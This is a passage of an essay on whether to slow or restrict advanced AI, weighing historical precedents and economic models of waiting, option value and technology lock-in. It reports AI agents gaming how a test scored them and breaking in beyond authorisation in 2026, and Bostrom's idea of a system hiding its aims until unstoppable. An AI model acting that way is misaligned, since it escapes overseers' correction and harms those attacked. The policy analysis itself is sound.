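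A second drawback of restraint is the loss of AI's benefits. Amodei moved from biology to AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. If a slowdown postpones a cure by three months, the patients who die in those months get none of its benefit. The seven-month pause in gene splicing is a poor guide to this loss because the technique had no practical use at the time. A ban on superintelligence would prevent more good than a slowdown if only superintelligence could find certain cures, but researchers could still use today's models in medicine. The size of the loss is as uncertain as the danger, and both consist mostly of things nobody has seen yet.

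Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Large companies can afford more lawyers and auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, similarly says that conflicting state laws fall most heavily on small businesses. Anthropic tried to spare small firms in its June proposal, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But the proposal calls for regular reviews of these limits, and a later government could lower them until they caught small firms.

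Anthropic's motives deserve suspicion, especially since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise is not clear evidence that investors welcomed a slowdown. But who gains from a rule is a separate question from whether it would reduce the danger. DuPont, too, expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the limits on CFCs were still right.

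### When influence over the outcome runs out

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that anyone deciding when to act should focus on "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before an AI held any political power. Most forecasts about AI instead concern the date when some powerful system will exist, which he argued is the wrong date for deciding when to act.

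He gave three examples. In one, a laboratory has an extremely capable system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems follow human intentions, and there is no time to persuade its competitors to wait. In another, AI has become so profitable that political opposition prevents any slowdown, even though its abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it. In the third, AI has become so good at persuasion that people can no longer agree on the facts, so no government takes the warnings seriously.

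The second example resembles the growth of revenue and investment since 2023, but the November elections suggest that political support for limits can grow at the same time. Nobody can tell from the spending alone whether opposition to limits has become too strong.

A critic replied beneath the essay that a point of no return is not a fact about the world in the way a historical date is. If a ball is falling and your net breaks when the ball hits it too fast, the last moment at which you can catch the ball depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo agreed that the date is relative to a group of people and the influence they have, and said he had meant it that way. The critic still objected to treating a gradual loss of influence as a single day.

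Whether it is too late to restrain advanced AI depends on the measure, and the answer can change if a government acquires a new power. A delay by one company stops working once its rivals are ahead. An American law works as long as the leading developers are subject to it, and a treaty could work for longer if its members could check one another's compliance. A rule based on computing power will weaken as engineers learn to build dangerous models with less of it, which Anthropic expects.

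Another commenter described the choice in two ways. In the first, people can steer slightly away from catastrophe now, but their influence shrinks each year. In the second, people cannot yet see the outcome they are trying to shape, and will know more and be able to do more later. Both can be true at once, as in the Collingridge dilemma, and Kokotajlo's argument does not show whether knowledge is growing faster than influence is shrinking.

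### Will a clear warning come in time?

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an accident serious enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. Governments can more safely wait if a warning shot is likely to come before an accident too large to recover from; otherwise they have to act on weaker evidence.

Developers improve AI in steps and use it widely, so badly behaved systems should cause trouble while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that trouble would serve as a warning. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system with its own aims might behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and act on those aims only once nobody could stop it. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would produce the least evidence of danger. OpenAI now says that its models have become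 harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This makes hidden misbehaviour harder to rule out, but it does not show that any model is hiding a plan.

The break-ins of July 2026 are the closest thing to a test so far. They support the view that warnings will be visible, since the agents' behaviour came to light within days and frightened both companies and voters. It is less clear what they were a warning of. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test scored them. A sceptic might see a badly secured test of hacking skills in which the agents hacked more widely than they should have, while someone more worried might stress that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had authorised.

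Earlier warnings were also ambiguous. The makers of leaded petrol could dismiss the deaths at Bayway as a factory problem, but the ozone hole was hard to explain away once an aircraft had measured the chlorine inside it. A warning changes policy most easily when people can trace it to the danger they fear, and they have no comparable measurement for loss of control over AI.

Warnings also take time to produce rules. In the five months after the break-ins, companies paused some training and signed a voluntary accord, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI. Even before July, Amodei had complained that politics was too slow, comparing it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Five months is quick compared with the response to tobacco or CFCs, but whether it is quick enough depends on how soon a worse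 incident could follow, which nobody knows.

### Tobacco, social media and Covid

People who distrust AI companies often compare them with cigarette makers. Both have sold a profitable product while holding evidence about its dangers that outsiders could not see. This is a good reason to give independent evaluators access to internal data, since researchers had to wait decades for the tobacco companies' files.

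The comparison with tobacco fails in other respects. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their product, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI talk publicly about the danger of AI and ask for rules. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, but nobody can run such a study on a loss of control that has not happened. Tobacco control never had a single deadline, but people who want to ban superintelligence fear a mistake that nobody could reverse.

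Politicians more often mention social media. At a Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Facebook opened in 2004. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 began only in December 2025. By then the platforms were hard for teenagers to leave, because their friends were already using them.

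The delay in regulating social media is harder to judge than Blumenthal's comparison suggests. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms the average teenager, since unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. If the harm is small, governments did not wait too long. Even if it is large, they had little evidence of it while the platforms were growing. With AI, serious warnings came before mass use. Chatbots are also easier to leave than social media, because people can switch without persuading their friends to follow. A country can set an age limit for social media on its own, but it cannot protect itself from a dangerous model abroad by regulating only its own companies.

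METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, and thinks that help from AI explains much of the speedup. People most often compare the speed of AI progress to that of Covid. In an epidemic, a government that waits until case numbers look alarming has already lost weeks. Economists have modelled whether similar reasons justify limiting the speed of a dangerous technology.

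In an epidemic, deaths roughly double a few weeks after infections do, but nobody knows of a similar rule connecting an AI model's abilities to the harm it does. A model could become twice as good at programming and be no more dangerous, or pass some threshold and be far more dangerous. The effect of a lockdown also appears in hospital records within weeks, so ministers can adjust the policy, while a successful slowdown of AI might look the same as an unnecessary one.

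Requiring outside evaluators and incident reports for AI is more like the testing that Britain failed to expand in February 2020 than like the lockdown. As with testing, these measures would do little harm if the threat proved small. But a government would learn less from them than from testing, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control, whereas a swab can show whether a person is infected.

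## Is earlier action cheaper?

Some dangers are easier to stop while they are small, which is the usual argument for acting early. This was true of the Nazi party and Covid-19. Ending the production of CFCs became easier with time, because by the time governments did it, chemists had developed replacements that did not exist when the first warning came. In the table below, the cost of acting means whatever an intervention would have required at the time, in money, lives, lost benefits or political support. It excludes the harm done in the meantime. The table also includes asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes fatal diseases, alongside the earlier cases.

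| Case | Warning date | Justified date | Action date | Cost of acting as time passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi party inside Germany | 1923 | 1923 for keeping Hitler in prison; summer 1930 for action against the whole party | No lasting action | Rose; by late 1932 the army feared a civil war |
| Hitler's expansion | 1933 | March 1936, or March 1939 for a government that wanted to be sure | September 1939 | Military cost rose, political cost fell |
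| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1950 for warnings; end of 1954 for restrictions | From the mid-1960s | Level at first, then fell as fewer people smoked |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1925 for keeping sales suspended; 1965 at the latest for restrictions | 1973 in the United States; 2021 in the last country | Rose as engines and refineries adapted to lead, then fell |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | About 1930 for strict dust control; 1964 for a ban, which *The Lancet* still disputed in 1967 | 1931 for dust in factories; 1999 for a ban | Ending new use became cheaper, removing old asbestos more expensive |
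| CFCs | 1974 | 1976 for aerosols; 1980 for a freeze on other uses | 1978 for American aerosols; 1987 for the treaty | Fell as substitutes arrived |
| Gene splicing | 1973 | 1974, though James Watson later disagreed | 1974 | Low, but about to rise as companies formed |
| Swine flu | Early 1976 | March for making a vaccine; doubtful for giving it to healthy adults | October 1976 | About to rise for making the vaccine, otherwise level |
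| Covid-19 in England | January 2020 | February for more testing; 16 March for a lockdown, though some critics reject any lockdown | 23 March 2020 | Rose within days |
| Advanced AI | By 2023 | Disputed | No federal law by early December 2026 | Rising with investment, though support for limits is growing too |

### Why action sometimes became cheaper

Substitutes did the most to reduce the cost of acting. A ban on CFC refrigerants in the 1970s would have left households without a safe refrigerator, but when manufacturers switched to substitutes twenty years later, most people did not notice. By 1985 American refiners could replace most of the lead in petrol for less than drivers would save on repairs and fuel.

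Later action can also be easier because it has more support from other countries and the public. American CFC makers feared a national ban that would spare their European competitors, and a treaty removed that objection. Chamberlain could not have led a united country into war in 1938, but he could a year later. Restricting cigarettes is easier when one adult in ten smokes than when four men in five do.

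None of these arrived simply because time passed. DuPont largely stopped searching for CFC substitutes when regulation became unlikely. Some American oil refineries insulated with mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s, but Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, write that industry cartels held substitutes back and that asbestos was cheap because its makers did not pay for the illness it caused. They argue that tighter rules would have raised its price and brought better substitutes sooner. A government that waits for a substitute before it regulates may therefore remove the main reason for anyone to develop one. British consent to war in 1939 came from Hitler's occupation of Prague, by which time the Czech army no longer existed to fight him.

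### The Dutch asbestos estimate

Delay can be expensive even when acting becomes cheaper, because the harm continues. Asbestos is one of the few cases where someone has estimated the cost of delay.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of the workers with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but hardly enforced them, bringing only two prosecutions by 1968. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that normally kills within a year. A few months of exposure seemed enough to cause it, and some victims' only exposure was playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

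The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 study by H. Heerings for Greenpeace that estimated what a ban in 1965 would have saved.

| | Expected, 1969 to 2030 | Avoided by a ban in 1965 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 52,600 | 34,000 | 18,600 |
| Building and compensation costs, in guilders | 67 billion | 41 billion | 26 billion |

On these figures, an earlier ban would have prevented almost two-thirds of the cases. It could not have prevented them all, because many people had already inhaled the dust by 1965, and mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure.

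The estimate depends on people obeying the ban and substitutes being safe, and it leaves out the ban's cost. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, so some users in 1965 would have had to pay much more or do without. The medical journal *The Lancet* wrote in 1967 that asbestos was "often irreplaceable" and could save more lives than it endangered, because it protected buildings from fire and improved brakes. Gee and Greenberg object that the journal offered little evidence and grossly underestimated the deaths.

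The estimated number of victims, about 850 a year, may be too high. A later forecast in *Asbestos, Environmental Pollution, and Council Decision Making* put deaths from the most common form of mesothelioma at close to 12,400 between 2000 and 2028, or about 430 a year. Knol, writing for the Dutch public health institute, reports some 400 mesothelioma deaths in 2007. Lung cancer and asbestosis could account for part of the difference, especially if "victims" includes people who fell ill but did not die. Using 1993 as the end date also overstates the delay, because the Dutch had already banned crumbly asbestos products in 1983, according to Atlas Leefomgeving. But even if earlier action would have prevented only half the estimated number of victims, 28 years of delay harmed about 17,000 people in a country that then had about 15 million.

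During the delay, building without asbestos became easier and cheaper each year, but builders kept installing it, which added to the eventual cost of removing it.

### A simple model of waiting

Waiting to act on asbestos looks foolish in hindsight because the danger was real. But officials who receive a warning do not know whether the threat is real, and acting on every warning would be expensive.

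Suppose that stopping a threat now costs 1, whether or not it is real. If officials wait until they know, a false alarm costs them nothing, but a real threat costs 10, made up of 2 in harm during the wait and 8 to suppress the threat once it has grown. If the probability that the threat is real is *p*, waiting costs 10*p* on average, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 10%. At 15%, for example, acting now costs less on average, even though 17 out of 20 interventions will be responses to false alarms.

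With 20 threats that each have a 5% chance of being real, the result reverses. Acting on all of them costs 20. On average one is real, so waiting costs an average of 10. If the threats are unrelated, there is a 36% chance that none is real and waiting costs nothing, and about an 8% chance that three or more are real and waiting costs at least 30.

Officials could also use a holding measure that costs 0.2, stops the threat from growing and prevents the interim harm. They lift the measure if the threat proves false, or pay 1 to suppress the threat if it proves real. The average cost per threat is 0.2 + *p*, so the 20 threats cost 5 in total, half the cost of waiting.

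| Probability that the threat is real | Wait | Act now | Hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | Hold |
| 15% | 1.50 | 1 | 0.35 | Hold |
| 50% | 5.00 | 1 | 0.70 | Hold |
| 90% | 9.00 | 1 | 1.10 | Act now |

Holding is cheaper than waiting above about 2% (0.2 divided by 9) and cheaper than acting now below 80%.

These results depend on several assumptions:

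- Officials know the probability, and want the lowest cost on average.
- Early action always works, and costs the same against a false alarm as against a real threat.
- The truth emerges without further expense, and while officials can still suppress the threat.
- A cost next year counts as much as a cost today.
- The holding measure works completely, officials can lift it at no cost, and it does not stop them from learning the truth.

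Changing the numbers or relaxing some of these assumptions shows which ones matter most.

| Change | Acting beats waiting above | Holding is cheapest between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% and 80% |
| Late suppression costs 1, the same as early action | 33% | 10% and 80% |
| Substitutes reduce the cost of late suppression to 0.5 | 40% | 10% and 100% |
| Early action costs 3, because people lose more benefits | 30% | 3% and 93% |
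| Early action fails half the time, and the full cost of 10 follows | 20% | 5% and 80% |
| The holding measure prevents only half of the extra cost | 10% | 4% and 15% |
| The holding measure costs 0.8, perhaps because it has to last longer | 10% | 9% and 20% |
| The harm is 1,000 and nobody can suppress it | 0.1% | 0.02% and 80% |

Whether to act or wait depends mostly on how the cost of acting early compares with the total cost of being late. If suppression never becomes more expensive, officials can wait until the threat is about three times as likely as the basic model requires for action. If substitutes are on the way, a holding measure is better than full action however likely the threat is. This fits CFC refrigerants in 1980, when a freeze made more sense than a ban.

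Holding is the best policy over a wide range only if it works well and imposes little burden. A measure that stops half the growth is worth using only between about 4% and 15%, because officials often end up bearing its burden and still facing a large threat. This happened in England in the autumn of 2020, when the government imposed local restrictions and then a national lockdown.

The last row of the table is the most important and the easiest to misuse. When the harm is enormous and permanent, action is worthwhile even if the threat is very unlikely. But nobody can tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 0.05% for an event that has never happened, and the two lead to opposite decisions. People can also justify almost any intervention by imagining a large enough disaster. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument for invading Iraq, and the invasion cost far more than the 1 assumed in this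 model. The formula is therefore most useful for choosing among cheap measures, where an error in the probability does limited damage.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more general explanation of why a reversible step can be better than an irreversible one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that anyone deciding whether to develop wild land should consider the chance to learn more before the land is gone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also credits the economist Claude Henry, who published the idea the same year.

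Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains it with a two-period model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a valley brings in 10 at once. Later, there is a 60% chance that the development brings in another 100 and a 40% chance that it causes a loss of 100, perhaps because the valley's plants turn out to be valuable. Nobody can undo the development.

| Plan | Average result |
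|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 + 60 − 40 = 30 |
| Leave the valley alone for now, then decide without learning anything | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Leave the valley alone for now, then develop only if the news is good | 60 |

A planner who forgets about the chance to learn values leaving the valley alone at 20 instead of 60. Developing it is worth 30, so this planner develops at once, while one who counted the chance to learn would wait. The difference of 40 between 20 and 60 is the quasi-option value of leaving the valley alone.

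Waiting is not always right, as Arrow and Fisher acknowledged. If developing the valley brought in 50 at once instead of 10, developing now would yield 70 and be the better choice. Waiting is also pointless if no new information will arrive.

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act, because a restriction can be as hard to undo as the thing it restricts. The OECD uses global warming as an example. Money spent on reducing emissions can't be recovered if the danger proves small, which is a reason to wait, but warming may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act. The stronger case is for avoiding whichever mistake would be larger and harder to correct.

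Ordinary people also value the chance to wait before committing to something good. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. According to the OECD, they valued the chance to learn for another year before committing at more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. The survey was small, but it shows that a government can lose public support by asking for a permanent commitment too early.

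Several measures in the historical cases were hard to undo. Nobody could undo the swine flu vaccinations. The United States kept warning labels on saccharin for more than twenty years. Under Estonia's supposedly temporary emergency rule, free party politics had not returned by the time the Soviets occupied the country. By contrast, when scientists announced a pause in gene splicing, they also planned a conference to review it, so they could then either continue the pause or end it.

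Option value may be small in practice. Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied Costa Rican forests and found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that properly valuing the forest's known benefits mattered much more. The OECD found too few other studies to say whether this result is typical. The early evidence on cigarettes was already strong, so governments mainly needed to count the expected deaths, and option value would have added little.

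### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Arrow and Fisher's planner makes one decision about one valley. A technology such as AI can spread through one industry after another, so a government can also influence how fast it spreads. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast such a technology should spread if it might turn out to be disastrous.

In their model, every industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may be coming. If it comes, some industries using the new technology will be unable to switch back and will suffer permanent damage, which will be greater the more capable the technology is by then. Each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that none will ever come. An industry should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the yearly risk of being trapped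 multiplied by the loss that would follow.

To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, that it would take 20 years to arrive on average (5% a year), and that half the industries using the technology could not switch back. An industry's yearly risk of being stuck with the technology when disaster strikes is therefore 0.5% at first (20% × 5% × 50%). The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The industries where the damage would be smallest should adopt the technology first, and adoption should usually start slowly and then accelerate.

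| Yearly improvement of the new technology (2% for the old one) | Time until every industry should be using it |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | About 40 years |
| 3.8% | Almost 60 years |

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that its possible damage also grows faster. The other is that when the future gains are very large, delaying them by a few years loses only a small part of them, while a disaster could cancel most of them. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. In industries where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

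Private companies would move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. If AI spreads false information through social media, for example, it may harm democracy while earning money for the platforms. Taxing every industry at the same rate would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date can correct it.

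Acemoglu and Lensman use the periods of 40 and 60 years as illustrations, and they warn readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. Part of the delay is unrelated to danger, because the new technology in their example starts out no better than the old one. By their formula, no industry should use the version that improves at 2.6% until about 18 years have passed. The technology also improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, which is unrealistic for companies that pay for research out of their sales. The model is therefore about limiting where people use AI, and is little help in deciding whether laboratories should stop building it. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse.

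### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption for policy is that people learn about a technology's danger equally fast however little they use it. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, caution also delays finding out whether it is safe.

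Fisher and Hanemann argued in 1985 that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information needed. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the coast of California. How much development is enough depends on how soon further development stops adding information, since the company may learn nearly everything from a few wells. They thought such cases were uncommon for environmental harm, which scientists can usually study without development. A biologist can test a valley's plants for medical uses without anyone flooding the valley.

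*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company learns about a technology by scaling it up and also as time passes. Scaling up is risky because the company cannot reverse it, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does. It is also more willing to take risks than society, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

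They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up by each date and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company chooses to go slower, it must have a reason to wait for possible bad news, and because the company is more willing to take risks than society, society would want to wait too. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. Under their conditions, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

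The proof does not determine how high the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. In their model, the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up, but this is difficult with AI because there is no agreed measure of dangerous ability. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period for new AI models is a cruder version of the idea, because its length of 60 to 90 days would not change with the evidence unless legislators amended the law.

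Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training was premature. They wrote that more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and that people had learned a great deal from building them. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, a few weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither the earlier lack of significant harm nor the break-in shows whether a pause was reasonable on the evidence available in March 2023. Their point about learning is stronger, because a pause would have delayed some of what researchers have since learned about how these systems misbehave.

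### When a holding measure teaches nothing

The simple model treated a holding measure as harmless to learning. Whether that is true depends on how the danger would reveal itself.

Swine flu was going to spread or disappear whether the government injected its vaccine or stored it, so stockpiling the vaccine would not have kept the government from finding out which. A freeze on CFCs in 1980 would not have delayed research much either, because decades of emissions were already in the air for researchers to measure. More testing for Covid-19 in February 2020 would have given ministers more information.

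The pause in gene splicing taught biologists little, because the evidence that reassured them could only come from experiments. When a danger can only be discovered by using a technology, small supervised trials are a better temporary measure than a complete stop. This works if a failed trial would do no lasting harm. It would not work for mirror bacteria, because making even the first one could be disastrous.

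Some dangers appear only after a product has been used and time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in their model, and it was the main difficulty with asbestos, which took 20 to 25 years to cause lung cancer. By the time a study had shown how a given amount of dust affected workers, factories had usually become cleaner, and their owners could say that the results no longer applied. Testing that claim would take another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The same problem affects vapes today. Restricting a new product for five years will not reveal its effects after forty, so officials have to rely on animal experiments and on evidence from the people exposed earliest or most heavily. For asbestos, these included insulation workers, whom researchers neglected for years in favour of factory staff.

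If officials learn nothing while a holding measure is in place, they have no natural point at which to end it. At 0.2 a year in the simple model, five years of holding would cost as much as full action and leave the original question unanswered. The measure can still be worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model as a separate reason for a speed limit, because safety research, new laws or vaccines may make a dangerous technology tolerable. They assume that this becomes harder once the technology is in wide use. Much of the value of restricting social contact in 2020 came from using time this way, because people who avoided infection until the following year could be vaccinated first.

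## What makes a threat seem unstoppable

A government can conclude that acting now is better than waiting and still do nothing, because its members think nobody can stop the threat any more. Sometimes they are right, as in 1950, when no British minister could have taken cigarettes away from four-fifths of the country's men. But some threats survive mainly because people believe that resistance is hopeless. We can tell the two apart by imagining that everyone suddenly learned what everyone else privately wanted. Smokers would still have been addicted, but a regime that survives because each citizen thinks he is alone in hating it would be in serious danger of falling.

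### How an early lead becomes permanent

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Makers learn from experience, and users benefit from having the same equipment as their neighbours. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how this can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best one. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis) discusses Arthur's simplest example, in which the first person to adopt technology A gains 10 and the first to adopt technology B would gain 4. Every ten further adopters of A add 1 to its payoff, while every ten further adopters of B add 3.

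| Earlier adopters | Payoff from A, if they all chose A | Payoff from B, if they had all chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 people have chosen A, the next one gains 20 from A. If those 100 had chosen B instead, the next person would gain 34. Nobody switches, because B has no users and anyone who chose it now would gain only 4.

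A government that preferred B could pay people to choose it. At the start, the first person would need a subsidy of 6, and later people would need less, until B paid as much as A after about 20 people. If payoffs rise evenly, the total comes to about 63. Once 100 people have chosen A, the first subsidy would have to be 16, and the government would have to subsidise about 54 people at a total cost of about 435. A subsidy of 10 per person would be more than enough at the start but would achieve nothing at this later stage. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset.

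Chance can also decide which technology wins, so its dominance does not prove that it was bound to win. In Arthur's fuller model, half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If enough of those who prefer A happen to come early, A's lead eventually grows large enough that even people who naturally prefer B choose A. Arthur thought petrol cars might have beaten steam cars this way, because one or two petrol models were temporarily better at the end of the 1890s.

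Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior product. If a rival product would be better for enough people, anyone who sees this can buy the rights to it and sell it cheaply to the first users. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977 because VHS tapes could record for longer. In *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), they wrote that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets had no empirical support.

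Their objection is a good reason not to assume that a popular product will last. It applies less well to leaded petrol, which harmed many children who never bought any. A company selling a safer fuel could not have charged those children for protecting them, so it had less to gain from breaking the lock-in than society did.

### Momentum, jobs and revenue

The historian Thomas Hughes described a broader form of entrenchment, which he called technological momentum. A large technology acquires factories, managers and specialised engineers, and these people look for ways to keep using their skills and equipment. Hughes's example was the German chemical company BASF, which learned to make ammonia under very high pressure before and during the First World War. After the war its chemists applied their skills to other products, including petrol made from coal. This petrol could not compete with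 ordinary petrol on price. In December 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, signed an agreement in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price and a market for the petrol. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the technology had helped draw it towards the Nazis.

He thought people could overcome momentum and redirect an established system by putting pressure on many parts of it at once. After 1970, for example, fuel prices, pollution laws and foreign competition led American car makers to build smaller and cleaner cars. Leaded petrol disappeared from American filling stations in much the same way, because new exhaust equipment and health limits both required its removal.

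Workers and governments that depend on an industry's money also resist change. They know what they would lose, while most of the people who would benefit don't know that they would. For example, nobody can tell which smokers will avoid cancer because of a tax. But dependence can look greater than it is. British ministers feared losing tobacco revenue in the 1950s, even though the 1947 tax increase had raised that revenue.

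### Rivals who fear stopping alone

Two companies or countries may both want to stop and still continue because each fears that the other won't stop. Suppose each scores 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops alone. The result depends on what a party scores by continuing alone.

| Score for continuing alone | Best reply if the other stops | Best reply if the other continues | What happens |
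|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Continue | Continue | Both continue, though both would prefer that both stopped |
| 2 | Stop | Continue | Either, depending on what each expects |

If continuing alone scores 4, a promise to stop is worthless without inspections or penalties. If it scores 2, each side does better by stopping if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. In that case, the race can continue purely because both sides expect it to. Governments can sometimes turn the first situation into the second by making it less profitable to continue alone, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it.

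Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that people tend to imagine every attempt at coordination as one in which rivals have reason to race. She argues that if an AI system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they gain nothing by building it first. Rivals who agreed on this would have no reason to race, but a company that thinks the danger is small still has a strong reason to continue. Grace also acknowledges the objection that campaigners would mostly slow down the most careful developers and leave the lead to reckless ones.

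### Hidden opposition

People who oppose something often keep quiet because they think few others agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran built a model of this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join. In a group of ten, one person's threshold can determine whether a protest spreads.

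| | Thresholds (% of the population) | Protesters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Second town | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

In the first town, one person protests whatever the others do. That is 10% of the population, but nobody else will join until 20% are protesting, so the protest ends there. The second town is the same, except that one of the others will join at 10% instead of 20%. That person brings the total to 20%, which is enough for a third to join, and the protest grows until only one person stays at home. People in the two towns hold almost the same private opinions, and an observer would have found both towns equally calm the day before.

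Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5% of East Germans surveyed said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, while 76% said it had completely surprised them. These answers are especially convincing because people usually claim in hindsight that they saw an event coming.

Kuran acknowledged that his model can explain why a regime might collapse suddenly but cannot show that a particular regime will, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Silence may also mean that people are content or secretly support the threat. The votes from other parties for the AfD's speaker in Saxony-Anhalt suggest such secret support.

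People also join a movement because they expect it to win. The Nazi party had about 850,000 members when Hitler became chancellor and roughly 2.5 million three months later. Many of the new members wanted to keep or get jobs, and their arrival made the party look even harder to resist. Arthur thought a technical standard could likewise become dominant simply because enough people expected it to.

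Claiming that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about, so anyone who profits from that outcome has a reason to repeat the claim. In 1925, Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley wrongly claimed that only lead would stop engine knock. Their claim made a choice between fuels look like a choice between lead and no progress.

### Accepting what seems certain

Several experiments suggest that people dislike an outcome less when they think it is going to happen. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in California in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly by experts, ranging from Al Gore winning by eight points (51% to 43%) to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. They then rated how desirable each man's victory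 would be.

Republicans rated Bush lower and Gore higher as Gore's victory seemed more likely. When Gore seemed likely to lose, Democrats rated him lower and Bush slightly higher, though the rise in Bush's ratings was not quite statistically significant. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

People could also tell from the forecasts which candidate was more popular, and that might have influenced their answers. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with 203 Stanford students. The students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Some read about an increase and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or very small. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even when it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes.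 They still strongly preferred cuts to increases, so likelihood only reduced their dislike of a large increase. Only about 17 students read each of the experiment's 12 versions.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested whether opinions change when an expected event actually happens. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies:

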